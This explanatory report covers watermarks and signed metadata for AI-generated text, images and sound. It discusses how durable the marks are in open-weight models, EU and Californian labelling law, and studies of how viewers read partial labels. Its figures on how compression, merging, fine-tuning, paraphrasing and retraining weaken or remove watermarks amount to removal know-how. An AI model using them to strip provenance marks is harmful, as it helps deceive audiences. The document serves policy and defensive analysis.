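| MarkTune, Qwen3-4B | 96.4% | 75.4% | 58.4% | – |
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | 92% | 77–86% | 28% | 17% |
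| Merge-adversarial training, Llama-3.1-8B, English text | 98.0% | – | 47.0% | 34–51% |
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 100% | – | 100% on news, 69.9% on answers |

The researchers used different models and changed them in different ways, so the rows do not rank the methods. Zhao and colleagues merged the watermarked model with its unwatermarked original, as did Xue and colleagues, while Scharff and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of the watermarked model. The fine-tuning for OpenMark was 1,500 steps on mathematics problems, while for OpenStamp it was general training in following instructions.

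The losses from compression are surprising after the earlier results on Llama-2-7B. The stricter threshold partly explains them. One common 8-bit tool cut OpenMark's detection rate from 92 to 77 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but only from 99 to 93 per cent at 5 per cent. The compressed model's texts still scored well above chance, but many no longer passed the stricter threshold. The choice of tool also matters, sometimes more than the amount of compression. With one 4-bit tool, OpenMark's rate was still 91 per cent.

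OpenMark's detection rates after merging and after fine-tuning on mathematics are low, but they are at least twice those of the three older methods that Xue and colleagues tested. The best of those methods detected 14 per cent of texts after the same merge and 8 per cent after the same fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on programming data, OpenMark's advantage was smaller, at 17 per cent against 12. The advantage comes partly from an additional training step. The researchers found that watermarks fade mainly when the model trains on tokens the watermark disfavours, and they trained the model to be less sensitive to such training.

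Scharff and colleagues applied a similar idea to merging, which is common. People have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Their method, merge-adversarial training, temporarily blends the watermarked model with the original at every training step and adjusts the weights so that the blend still produces watermarked text. This trains the watermark to work at partial strength.

In one test, one copy of the watermarked model was fine-tuned on German and another on mathematics, and the two were then merged equally. Detection on German text was 70.4 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for ordinary distillation. On mathematics it was 53.0 per cent compared with 8.3, and on English 47.0 compared with 34.8.

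The merged model had a stronger watermark than either of the fine-tuned copies that went into it, neither of which had a detection rate above 40 per cent on German text. A plausible reason is that both copies still contained the watermark, but each had drifted away from it in a different direction. Merging halved each drift, and what remained of the shared watermark was strong enough because the model had learned to work with a diluted one.

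Merge-adversarial training barely helped watermarks survive fine-tuning. In the unmodified model, detection rates were 96 to 99 per cent across English, German and mathematics. Fine-tuning cut them to between 17 and 54 per cent, about the same as for ordinary distillation. The method also tripled the computing required, using eight graphics processors for about six hours instead of four for about four. For a model this small, a large developer would hardly notice that cost.

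Suppose that people publish 1,000 texts written with a model carrying the OpenMark watermark. Half come from unaltered copies, 200 from compressed ones, 200 from fine-tuned ones and 100 from merged ones. With the lower compression figure in the table, the detector would find about 676 texts, compared with 920 if every copy were unaltered. The shares are invented, but the example suggests that even an imperfect watermark could identify most output from users who don't care whether it is there.

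These durability tests used small models. Apart from the GPT-2 experiment, the figures above come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. The results may not hold for models that large. But an ordinary home computer can run models of the tested size, so the results do apply to the models that casual users are likely to have.

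### Checking for many watermarks at once

In laboratory tests, researchers usually look for one watermark whose key they know. A platform or newspaper that receives an unfamiliar text would have to check for the watermarks of many developers.

The chance of a false positive grows with the number of watermarks checked. If 100 developers each supply a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, a human-written text has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one of them. To keep the overall rate near 1 per cent, each detector could allow only one false positive in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues found that, at that threshold, MarkTune's detection rate fell from 96.4 to 80.0 per cent and a distilled watermark's fell from 76.2 to 30.2 per cent, before anyone had altered the model.

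The detectors can at least distinguish one model's text from another's. Xue and colleagues put a different OpenMark watermark into each of three models and ran each detector on the output of all three. Each detector flagged between 90.9 and 92.2 per cent of its own model's texts, and at most 1.3 per cent of the others'.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. MarkTune's detection rate was 96.4 per cent for 200 tokens, 73.6 per cent for 100 and 41.4 per cent for 50, which is roughly the length of a long social media post. These figures are again for an unaltered model.

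Some detectors also depend on the developer's continued cooperation. The detector for the original Kirchenbauer watermark only counts tokens, which is fast and takes little compute. MarkTune's detector has to process the text with the original model. OpenStamp's detector compares how likely the text is under the original and watermarked models, so the developer has to keep the original last layer private and run the detector as a service. If the developer goes out of business, the service may disappear while people keep using the model. Bakshi and colleagues also note that, unlike z, OpenStamp's typical score for unwatermarked text varies with who or what wrote it, so a score alone doesn't give the probability of a false alarm.

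### Pictures, sound and video

A text of 200 tokens offers at most 200 places to hide a signal, but a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 3 million colour values. A developer can therefore hide a much stronger signal in the picture without visibly changing it. But people routinely crop, resize and compress pictures, and a detector has to find the signal after these changes. Sound and video go through similar changes when people cut clips or upload them to platforms.

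Zhao and colleagues distinguish three places for a watermark in any medium: a component of the model, the sampling process that generates the content, or the finished file. Only a watermark in the model's components stays with the weights when someone downloads them. Meta's AudioSeal and Video Seal, both from 2024, are not part of a generator's weights because they are separate programs that watermark finished recordings. VideoShield, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is also not part of the weights because it hides its pattern in the random noise from which a video generator starts.

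Some image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. In 2025, Jovanović and colleagues adapted the favoured-token method to these models. A text detector can read tokens directly, but an image detector has to convert pixels back into tokens. The conversion often gives different tokens from the ones the model generated, which weakens the watermark, so the researchers also trained the converter to make fewer mistakes. When Xue and colleagues tried this method on an unaltered image model from 2021, they detected 90 per cent of its pictures at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, while a standard measure of image quality became 4.6 per cent worse.

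In many other image and sound generators, one part produces a compressed description of the content and another, the decoder, expands it into pixels or sound. Stable Signature, a 2023 method from researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria, trains the decoder to watermark every picture it produces. But people often combine parts from different models, and a picture made with another decoder has no watermark.

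San Roman and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence in *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2025). They watermarked all the recordings used to train a sound generator, so that the generator learned to produce watermarked sound with any decoder. After training the generator further, they still detected the watermark in more than 75 per cent of its output, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Most of the text methods perform worse after fine-tuning, even at a looser threshold, but the type and amount of training differed too much for a direct comparison.

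### Signed metadata on a private computer

Signed metadata fails differently because it is never part of the picture or sound. The signature protects a company's record from changes only because the company keeps the private key on its own server.

Cryptographic provenance records don't help when the user runs the generator, because the software may never create a record and the user can delete any it does create without leaving a trace. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent either problem.

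Including a signing key with the model would not solve the problem either, because anyone who downloaded the key could use it to sign anything, including a false statement that a synthetic picture came from a camera. The developer could instead keep the key on a server and have the user's software send each picture there for a signature. But signing would then depend on a company again, and it would work only for users who choose to connect.

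Users can also sign records with keys they create themselves. A program that checks the signature will correctly report that the record is intact, but this proves only that the key's owner signed it. The program also needs a list of trusted signers, such as camera manufacturers and news agencies. Signed metadata can help honest publishers prove where their material came from, but it cannot force others to disclose that they used AI.

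### Deliberate removal

Researchers have made progress in preventing accidental watermark loss, and they can measure that progress by repeating the same changes on each new method. Deliberate removal is much harder to defend against. Someone compressing a model stops once it is small enough, but someone trying to remove the watermark can choose changes that damage it and keep going as long as the model still writes well enough.

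Users who alter the weights to remove a watermark don't need to know the key, but without the detector they cannot be sure they have succeeded. Keeping the detector private therefore discourages some people, though it also makes it harder for newspapers and platforms to check texts themselves.

Attempts to remove a watermark are limited by how much they damage the model. Bakshi and colleagues tested one drastic way of removing their own watermark, and the model's perplexity was still 352 after training on 800 million tokens, compared with 15 before. But they tested only one approach, on a limited budget. Zhao and colleagues write that no watermark built into a model's weights is known to withstand someone able to retrain a model from scratch. Few individuals could afford to do this for a large model, but some companies and governments could, and they could then release the retrained model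 to everyone else.

Users can also weaken a watermark by rewriting the text instead of changing the model, and this works on closed models too. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a moderate automatic paraphrase reduced detection from 98.6 to 57.6 per cent for SynthID, and from 96.4 to 85.2 per cent for MarkTune. A heavier paraphrase reduced it to 7.4 per cent for SynthID and 25.4 per cent for MarkTune. At least against rewording, a watermark in the weights, such as MarkTune, can do as well as one that a company adds on its own servers, such as SynthID.

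Removing a watermark is worth the effort only if the watermarked model is noticeably better than every unmarked one available. If ten developers release comparable models and nine add a durable watermark, someone who wants unmarked text can download the tenth model.

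## What European and Californian labelling law asks of open-model developers

The EU's AI Act requires those who offer a finished AI system to mark its output, but a developer who publishes only the weights may legally release a model that leaves no watermark. California's AI Transparency Act has no exception for weights-only releases, and it also sets out what a developer must do after learning that someone has disabled the mark.

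### Who has to mark content in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. If the system generates images, video, sound or text, the provider has to mark the output and give people a way to detect the mark. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, have to label deepfakes. They also have to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

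The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements, but Article 50 still applies to them, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. A free image generator with an open licence therefore has to mark its pictures just as a commercial one does.

Article 50 does not cover models on their own or software components that are not themselves AI systems. The Commission only encourages their developers to build in marks where this is proportionate and feasible. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

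Suppose a developer uploads the weights of an image model to a hosting site, and a start-up downloads them, builds a website around them and sells pictures under its own brand. The start-up is now a provider, so it has to mark the pictures. It may rely on a watermark that the developer built into the weights, but it remains responsible if that watermark falls short of the legal standard. If the weights contain no watermark, the start-up can add one to each finished picture, because it controls the server. When a hobbyist runs the same weights at home, there is no company in between, and the developer has no duty to mark the pictures.

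The line between a model and a system is not always clear. A developer might publish the weights alone, the weights with a short script that runs them, or an installer that opens a window where the user types a request. The installer looks like a finished system, but the script is harder to classify. A developer who wants to avoid the labelling duty has a reason to publish less software, much as some industrial plants stayed just below a pollution threshold. Users would then have to find the missing software elsewhere, and that software might not mark its output.

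The guidelines also exclude source code, grammar correction and very short outputs such as image captions. Excluding code makes little difference because watermarks in code are weak.

### Private users and foreign developers

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not have to label what they make. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. If that person used a commercial app, its provider still has to mark the deepfake, so a platform could detect it. If they ran the model weights themselves at home, the deepfake may legally carry neither a mark nor a label, though other laws, such as those on defamation or fraud, still apply.

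A use counts as professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. A freelance designer who runs a downloaded model on a laptop therefore has to label deepfakes. Read literally, the rule also covers a habitual fraudster, who regularly earns money from fraud. But a label would ruin the fraud, and someone willing to risk prosecution for fraud is unlikely to worry about an additional fine for omitting the label.

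EU law covers foreign providers if they offer a system in the EU or if people there use its output. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU is not enough by itself. A US company that sells an image generator to Europeans clearly has to mark its images. A small team elsewhere that posts only model weights online has no such duty, so it hardly matters that fining it would be difficult.

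### European deadlines and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market got an extension to 2 December for marking, but not for labelling deepfakes. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €200,000 up to €6,000.

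The lower limit protects small companies from ruinous fines, but it also gives them less reason to comply. If the authorities examined one small company in ten and always imposed the maximum fine, the start-up's expected fine would be €600, which may be less than a day's programming costs. Authorities can also order a noncompliant product off the market, which a start-up with only one product may fear more than the fine.

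National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose system runs on their own general-purpose model. Anyone may file a complaint, so a researcher who finds a generator that does not mark its output can report it even if it has not harmed them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out more specific steps for meeting this requirement. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply, or show it by other means.

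Signatories have to add both signed metadata and a watermark to pictures, sound, video and text in file formats that can carry metadata. The metadata can hold a detailed record, and the watermark remains if a platform strips the metadata.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only in texts longer than 200 tokens. Because text watermarks can give misleading results, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. A teacher who wants to check a student's essay might therefore not have access.

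The Code requires signatories to keep their signing keys secret unless circumstances make this impossible, as they may when the software runs on a user's own computer. A signature made with an exposed key proves little, so marking on such a computer has to rely mainly on the watermark.

Measure 1.2 requires signatories' terms of use or documentation to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata marks. For open-source systems and models, signatories need only tell users in the documentation that leaving these marks in place is good practice. The Code acknowledges that signatories cannot guarantee what happens downstream.

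Such a notice will not stop someone who intends to deceive, but it might help users who would keep the mark if they knew about it, especially if the developer also explained which kinds of compression or fine-tuning damage the watermark. However, Measure 1.2 requires a notice only about metadata, so a developer could comply without mentioning the watermark, which is the layer users are more likely to damage by accident when they alter a model.

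A signatory that goes out of business or stops offering its detector without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities. Otherwise, a bankruptcy could leave thousands of people using a watermarked model whose output nobody can identify any more.

Developers of bare models may sign the Code even though Article 50 does not apply to them. The signatories include Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral, which have all released open-weight models. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The lighter scrutiny of signatories resembles the lighter inspections that US regulators gave to firms with clean records. It offers little to a developer that publishes only weights, because that developer has no marking duty for the authorities to inspect.

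### California's broader duty

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The governor then signed an amending bill, SB 1000, on 30 September, and the new rules applied immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

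SB 1000 removed the user threshold. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026). A student who posts an image generator online may have the same duties as Google. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.

Developers must put a hidden mark in pictures, video and sound. It must identify the developer, the system and its version, include the time of creation and a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. The mark can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. A watermark could therefore carry just a short code, which is easier to hide than a full record. SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label.

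Developers also have to provide a free tool that checks content for their marks, but they may direct people to someone else's tool if it meets the requirements. The student could then link to that tool instead of running a public service indefinitely.

California's marking duty doesn't cover text, so a developer who releases a text-only model there doesn't have to watermark its output. But a company that offers the same model as a chatbot in the EU has to mark its longer answers.

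The Californian Act does not exempt bare models. It describes hosting sites as sites that offer the source code or weights of a generative AI system, which suggests that publishing weights counts as making a system available. Hosting sites have their own duty from January 2027.

The Act is less clear about how good the mark in an open-weight model has to be. It requires one that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but only to the extent that this is technically feasible. No known mark meets that standard against a skilled person who controls the weights. On a lenient reading, a developer complies by including the best mark available for an open model. On a stricter reading, releasing the weights does not excuse a weaker mark if the developer could have kept the model on a server, where a stronger one is feasible. A court may eventually have to decide which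 reading applies.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a developer. If a court counted one violation a day, a developer would owe $150,000 for 30 days without a mark and about $1.8 million for a full year. The start-up with a turnover of €200,000 could therefore face a far larger penalty in California than in the EU, but California's penalties are small for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

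### Can a developer take back an open licence?

Most of the argument over SB 1000 and open models was about people who modify a model so that it no longer adds a mark. The Act calls them licensees because they use the model under the developer's licence. The legislature considerably changed how the bill treated them before it became law.

| | Original Act | Draft of June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
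| When granting the licence | Require the licensee to keep the system able to mark content | Require compliance and reserve the right to terminate | Tell the licensee about the Act's duties |
| When the developer learns that a licensee broke the rule | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours if the licensee is identifiable |
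| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | Repair it or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours of a notice |
| Report to the state's Attorney General | None | None | Required if the licensee does not report or does not act |

In June, GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Mozilla in objecting to the draft. Open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, because programmers who build on someone else's code need to know that its author cannot later withdraw permission, when other projects may depend on it. The coalition argued that a law forcing developers to revoke licences would undermine this assurance. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified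 and deployed a system. The coalition asked California to follow the EU's Code and accept a notice in the documentation.

Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, published a reply titled *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026). Kühn argued that the AI systems in wide public use are not open source, and that most people reach them through a thin app connected to a company's secret software. Kühn also pointed out that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent.

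This reply is persuasive about chatbots but less so about downloadable weights. A model whose training data is private may not meet a strict definition of open source, but its weights may still come with a standard open-source licence. The wording of that licence determines whether the developer can withdraw permission, regardless of whether the model meets the definition.

Kühn's other arguments concern the licences themselves. Permissive licences such as MIT, which let people do almost anything with the code, allow those who pass it on to add terms. A developer could therefore release a model under the MIT licence with an additional condition about marks. This would work for new releases but not for copies people had already received without the condition. Programmers would also have to read each developer's extra terms instead of relying on a licence they already know.

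Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require people who distribute modified versions to use the same licence. Kühn noted that the GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it, so it is irrevocable only for those who comply. It also forbids people to distribute a program if another legal obligation prevents them from meeting the licence's terms. Kühn concluded that the GPL could accommodate the Californian clause. But the GPL's rule on conflicting obligations restricts only distribution, whereas the draft also required licensees to stop using the model.

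WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document abuses on video, found the reply convincing and asked the legislature to keep mandatory termination. It argued that a developer's own compliance protects nobody once a licensee has removed the mark, and that only termination could stop that licensee from continuing indefinitely. WITNESS sent its letter on 17 August, and four days later the legislature amended the bill to let developers send a notice instead of terminating the licence.

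The trade group TechNet supported consistent transparency rules but objected that the draft made developers police their customers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The June draft already stated that developers did not have to monitor licensees, and the enacted text kept that protection.

### From discovery to a report in one week

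The final text removes most of the conflict with open licences. Suppose a developer learns at noon on a Monday that a named company has published a version of the developer's image model with the watermark disabled. By noon on Thursday, the developer must terminate the company's permission or send it a notice. If it sends the notice at the deadline, the company has until noon the following Monday to restore the mark or withdraw the model, and to report which it did. If the company does neither or fails to report, the developer must inform the Attorney General.

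The developer never has to revoke the licence. The company's duty to stop comes from state law, which can restrict the use of a product even when its copyright licence lasts forever and the developer cannot withdraw it.

This is a weaker form of third-party reporting than the Danish wage reports, because a developer reports a licensee only if it knows about the violation and the licensee has had a chance to fix it. The developer has no duty to look for violations, so it can avoid reporting by not looking. Outsiders could make this harder by sending the developer evidence, such as a link to the altered model and the name of the company that published it.

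The word "identifiable" also limits the rule. A company with a registered address clearly qualifies, but someone known only by a username may not. Even if the developer could message that user through the hosting site, the Attorney General might have nobody to sue.

Licensees who ignore a notice may face only a small penalty. According to TechInformed, the earlier Act let government lawyers seek a court order to stop licensees who continued after revocation. SB 1000 removed that provision. Licensees are still liable for $5,000 per violation, but the rule that counts each day as a separate violation mentions only developers, large platforms and camera makers. A licensee might therefore owe $5,000 only once for ignoring a notice. It could owe much more if a court decided that modifying and publishing the model made it a developer too.

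### Checking whether generators comply

The best audit of image generators, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, predates these duties. They found 19 systems that marked their output, but apparently only one used both metadata and a watermark. Nearly all 19 would therefore have needed another layer to meet the Code's standard.

An enforcement audit would also need more pictures from each system than that study's minimum of two. A system that marks a random 80 per cent of its pictures has a 64 per cent chance of marking both pictures in a sample of two, and so appearing to comply fully. With 20 pictures, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

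Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested five open models through Hugging Face's built-in tool. If someone repeated that test today, Article 50 would probably make whoever offers the tool, rather than the models' developers, responsible for any missing marks. A test of the downloaded weights might find no violation of Article 50. In California, the developers could be responsible as well.

Auditors would also have to check what happens to the mark after generation. WITNESS reviewed signed metadata on major platforms and reported that ordinary edits often broke it. The signature is tied to the exact contents of the file, so cropping a picture invalidates it. An editing program can create a new record that links to the old one, but many programs don't. WITNESS asked California to require such a record when a covered system makes minor changes to marked content. The enacted text does not include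 that requirement, so a generator may mark every picture while many of the copies people see carry no valid metadata.

Enforcement has barely had time to begin. The EU's marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December 2026. In California, SB 1000 changed the rules less than two months after the original Act took effect and ended any lawsuit filed under the old version over conduct the new version allows.

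### Which noncompliant actors the laws reach

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who never built in a mark | Covered when offering a finished system, but not when publishing bare weights | Covered at any size, for pictures, video and sound |
| Developer outside the jurisdiction | Covered when offering a system in the EU, but hard to fine without business there | Covered if the system is publicly accessible in California, but hard to sue from there |
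| User who loses the mark by ordinary modification | No duty for private use; a company that offers the altered system must mark its output | Must repair or stop after a notice, if the developer knows about the change and can identify the user |
| User who removes the mark to deceive | Must label deepfakes only if the use is professional | Same as for accidental loss |

As written, California's Act applies more broadly than EU law, particularly to developers who never built in a mark. A careless developer in San Francisco who releases an image model, even one that few people use, now has a legal reason to add a watermark. In the EU, the same developer can omit the watermark if the release contains only the model.

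The European approach is easier to enforce because it focuses on businesses that control what their systems produce. An inspector can test a website, find its owner and require a mark that users cannot switch off. California can do this too, but its Act also covers thousands of small developers whom nobody has listed, and many of their models will be passed between several people before generating a picture.

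California's notice could work well when a company that wants to comply damages the watermark by accident. The company might not have known that compressing the model would do this, and 96 hours may be enough to return to an earlier version. The notice is useless if nobody tests the altered model, because the developer then won't know of a violation to report.

Neither law does much about a person who uses an unmarked model at home to deceive people. The EU exempts private users from labelling, and California relies on the developer, who probably doesn't know the person exists. If someone complains, investigators might trace the person through a payment or a social media account, but the deception itself will usually be a more serious offence than the missing mark.

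## What people can infer when only some AI content is marked

Pictures from models that add no mark appear in the same feeds as pictures from companies that mark everything. A mark is good evidence that AI made a picture, because few genuine pictures carry one. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that a picture is genuine, because the picture might come from a generator that adds no mark or might have later lost its mark.

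### What a missing mark is worth

Let a be the share of items that AI made, and m the share of those items with a detectable mark. If genuine items never carry a mark, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is

a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)].

The chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is the share of all items that are AI-made and unmarked, divided by the share of all items that are unmarked. If AI made 300 of 1,000 pictures and 240 of those 300 carry a mark, 60 of the 760 unmarked pictures are AI-made, so an unmarked picture has a 7.9 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only 30 of the 300 carry a mark, 270 of the 970 unmarked pictures are AI-made, and the chance is 27.8 per cent, barely below the 30 per cent a viewer would have assumed without checking.

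| Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made | 10% of AI items marked | 50% marked | 80% marked | 95% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made 10% of all items | 9.1% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| AI made 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| AI made 60% | 57.4% | 42.9% | 23.1% | 7.0% |

A viewer can infer much more from a mark than from its absence, even if some marks are wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and 1 per cent of the genuine ones carry a mark by mistake, perhaps because a photographer used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust. If 80 per cent of the AI pictures are marked, 240 AI pictures and 7 genuine ones carry marks, so a marked picture has a 97 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only 10 per cent of the AI pictures are marked, the chance is still 81 per cent.

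Neither calculation is about truth. An AI picture can illustrate an accurate story, and a real photograph can have a false caption.

### Why the average compliance rate misleads

The m in the formula has to be the value for the kind of picture the viewer is looking at. An average over all AI pictures will be too high for deceptive ones, because people who want to deceive avoid marks.

Suppose that 280 of the 300 AI pictures are harmless and 20 are deceptive. If 238 of the harmless pictures and 2 of the deceptive ones carry a mark, average compliance is 80 per cent, but 18 of the 20 deceptive pictures have no mark. If a regulator then gets everyone who makes harmless pictures to comply, average compliance rises to 94 per cent, and the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made falls from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent. Viewers therefore have more reason to trust unmarked pictures in general, although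 the same 18 deceptive ones are among them.

Real posts show a similar gap. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand. They found 400 by searching for keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 100 by searching for keywords that mentioned AI, such as "madewithai". AI content was generally more likely to carry a platform's label when the keyword mentioned AI. Among the other 400 posts, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a label. A missing label therefore lowered the chance that one of these posts was a deepfake only slightly, from about 11 per cent to about 8 per cent.

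It is unclear why the other 29 had no label. Their makers may have used an unmarked model or removed the mark, or the platform may have ignored a mark that was there. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if it showed clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

### How people read partial labelling

Most viewers will never calculate any of this, so it matters what they conclude on their own from a missing label. Research on this question began with warnings attached to false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. These participants rated the tagged headlines as less accurate than a control group did, but they rated the untagged headlines, including the false ones, as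 more accurate.

Pennycook and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that when fact-checkers tag some false headlines, people can reasonably infer that an untagged headline is more likely to be true. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers correctly assess 40 per cent of each half. If they tag only the 20 false headlines they find, 50 of the remaining 80 are true, so an untagged headline's chance of being true rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If they also tag the 20 true headlines they have verified, only unchecked headlines remain untagged, and the chance returns to 50 per cent. In the researchers' second experiment, with 1,568 people, adding "TRUE" tags eliminated the effect that tags on false headlines had on whether people would consider sharing untagged ones.

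AI labels seem to have a similar but small effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six genuine photographs in April 2025 and asked whether each event had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057. The increase was about a fifth the size of the reduction, compared with about a third in Pennycook's first experiment.

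Much of that increase may be harmless. Looking at genuine photographs alone, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people believed them more, which is an improvement. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose about half as much, and that rise could have been due to chance. But the study was too small to show that the two increases differed.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 posts containing AI images or real photographs. Half the AI images and half the real photographs had true claims, and the rest had false ones. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. However, people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real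 photographs. Their belief in true claims with real photographs did not change.

The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true. This is a problem for provenance rules even if every AI image is labelled, because the lack of a label makes a misleading caption on a genuine photograph look more trustworthy. Incomplete labelling adds to the problem. When the researchers left a third of the AI images unlabelled, participants were worse at spotting false claims shown with AI images than when all of those images had labels.

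*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, however, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Its explanation is that labels implied that unlabelled images were genuine, but also made people more sceptical by reminding them that AI images were around. The balance between these two effects could easily differ between platforms, or change as people get used to labels.

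Labels can also tell people that a message is AI-generated without making it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found in an experiment with 1,601 Americans that an AI-written argument about public policy was about as persuasive with a label as without one.

When people cannot check where content came from, they may suspect genuine work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. People who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the photograph was real, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. Because the researchers could not randomly assign these beliefs, people who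 already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to call its photograph fake. Similarly, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, points out that readers on Amazon can suspect any book when they cannot verify who wrote it.

The experiments suggest that labelling some content modestly raises trust in unlabelled content overall, but their results conflict for unlabelled AI images. All of them measured reactions within a single survey, so they cannot show how people respond after months of seeing labels on some posts but not others.

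### From the generator to the viewer

A viewer learns of a mark only if the generator adds it, the file keeps it, the platform reads it and a label appears where people look. Suppose these steps succeed 90, 80, 70 and 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates shows that about 40 per cent of AI pictures would reach viewers with a visible label, even though each step succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time. If AI made 30 per cent of all pictures, an unlabelled one would still have about a 20 per cent chance of being AI-made.

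Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested in 2025 whether platforms label AI content. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

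The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained signed metadata, and posted it on eight platforms. None of them kept the metadata or let users see it, and only YouTube displayed any sign that the video was not real footage.

Two audits in 2026 found higher rates on most platforms. Indicator repeated its test in March with more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten popular generators, and 15 of these contained a machine-readable signal that a free tool could detect. They uploaded the files to four platforms, and a day later 36 of the 59 uploads had a label.

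| Share of AI uploads that got a label | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | – | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The two columns give only a rough measure of progress, because the audits used different generators and the second included only 8 to 17 uploads to each platform. The generator clearly matters. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March audit, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used for uploading.

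Some AI labels are easy to miss. In the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 per cent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

The researchers then downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. Most were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools look for. A platform can therefore read a mark, show a label and still pass on the file without the mark. If someone saves that file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has fewer marks to check.

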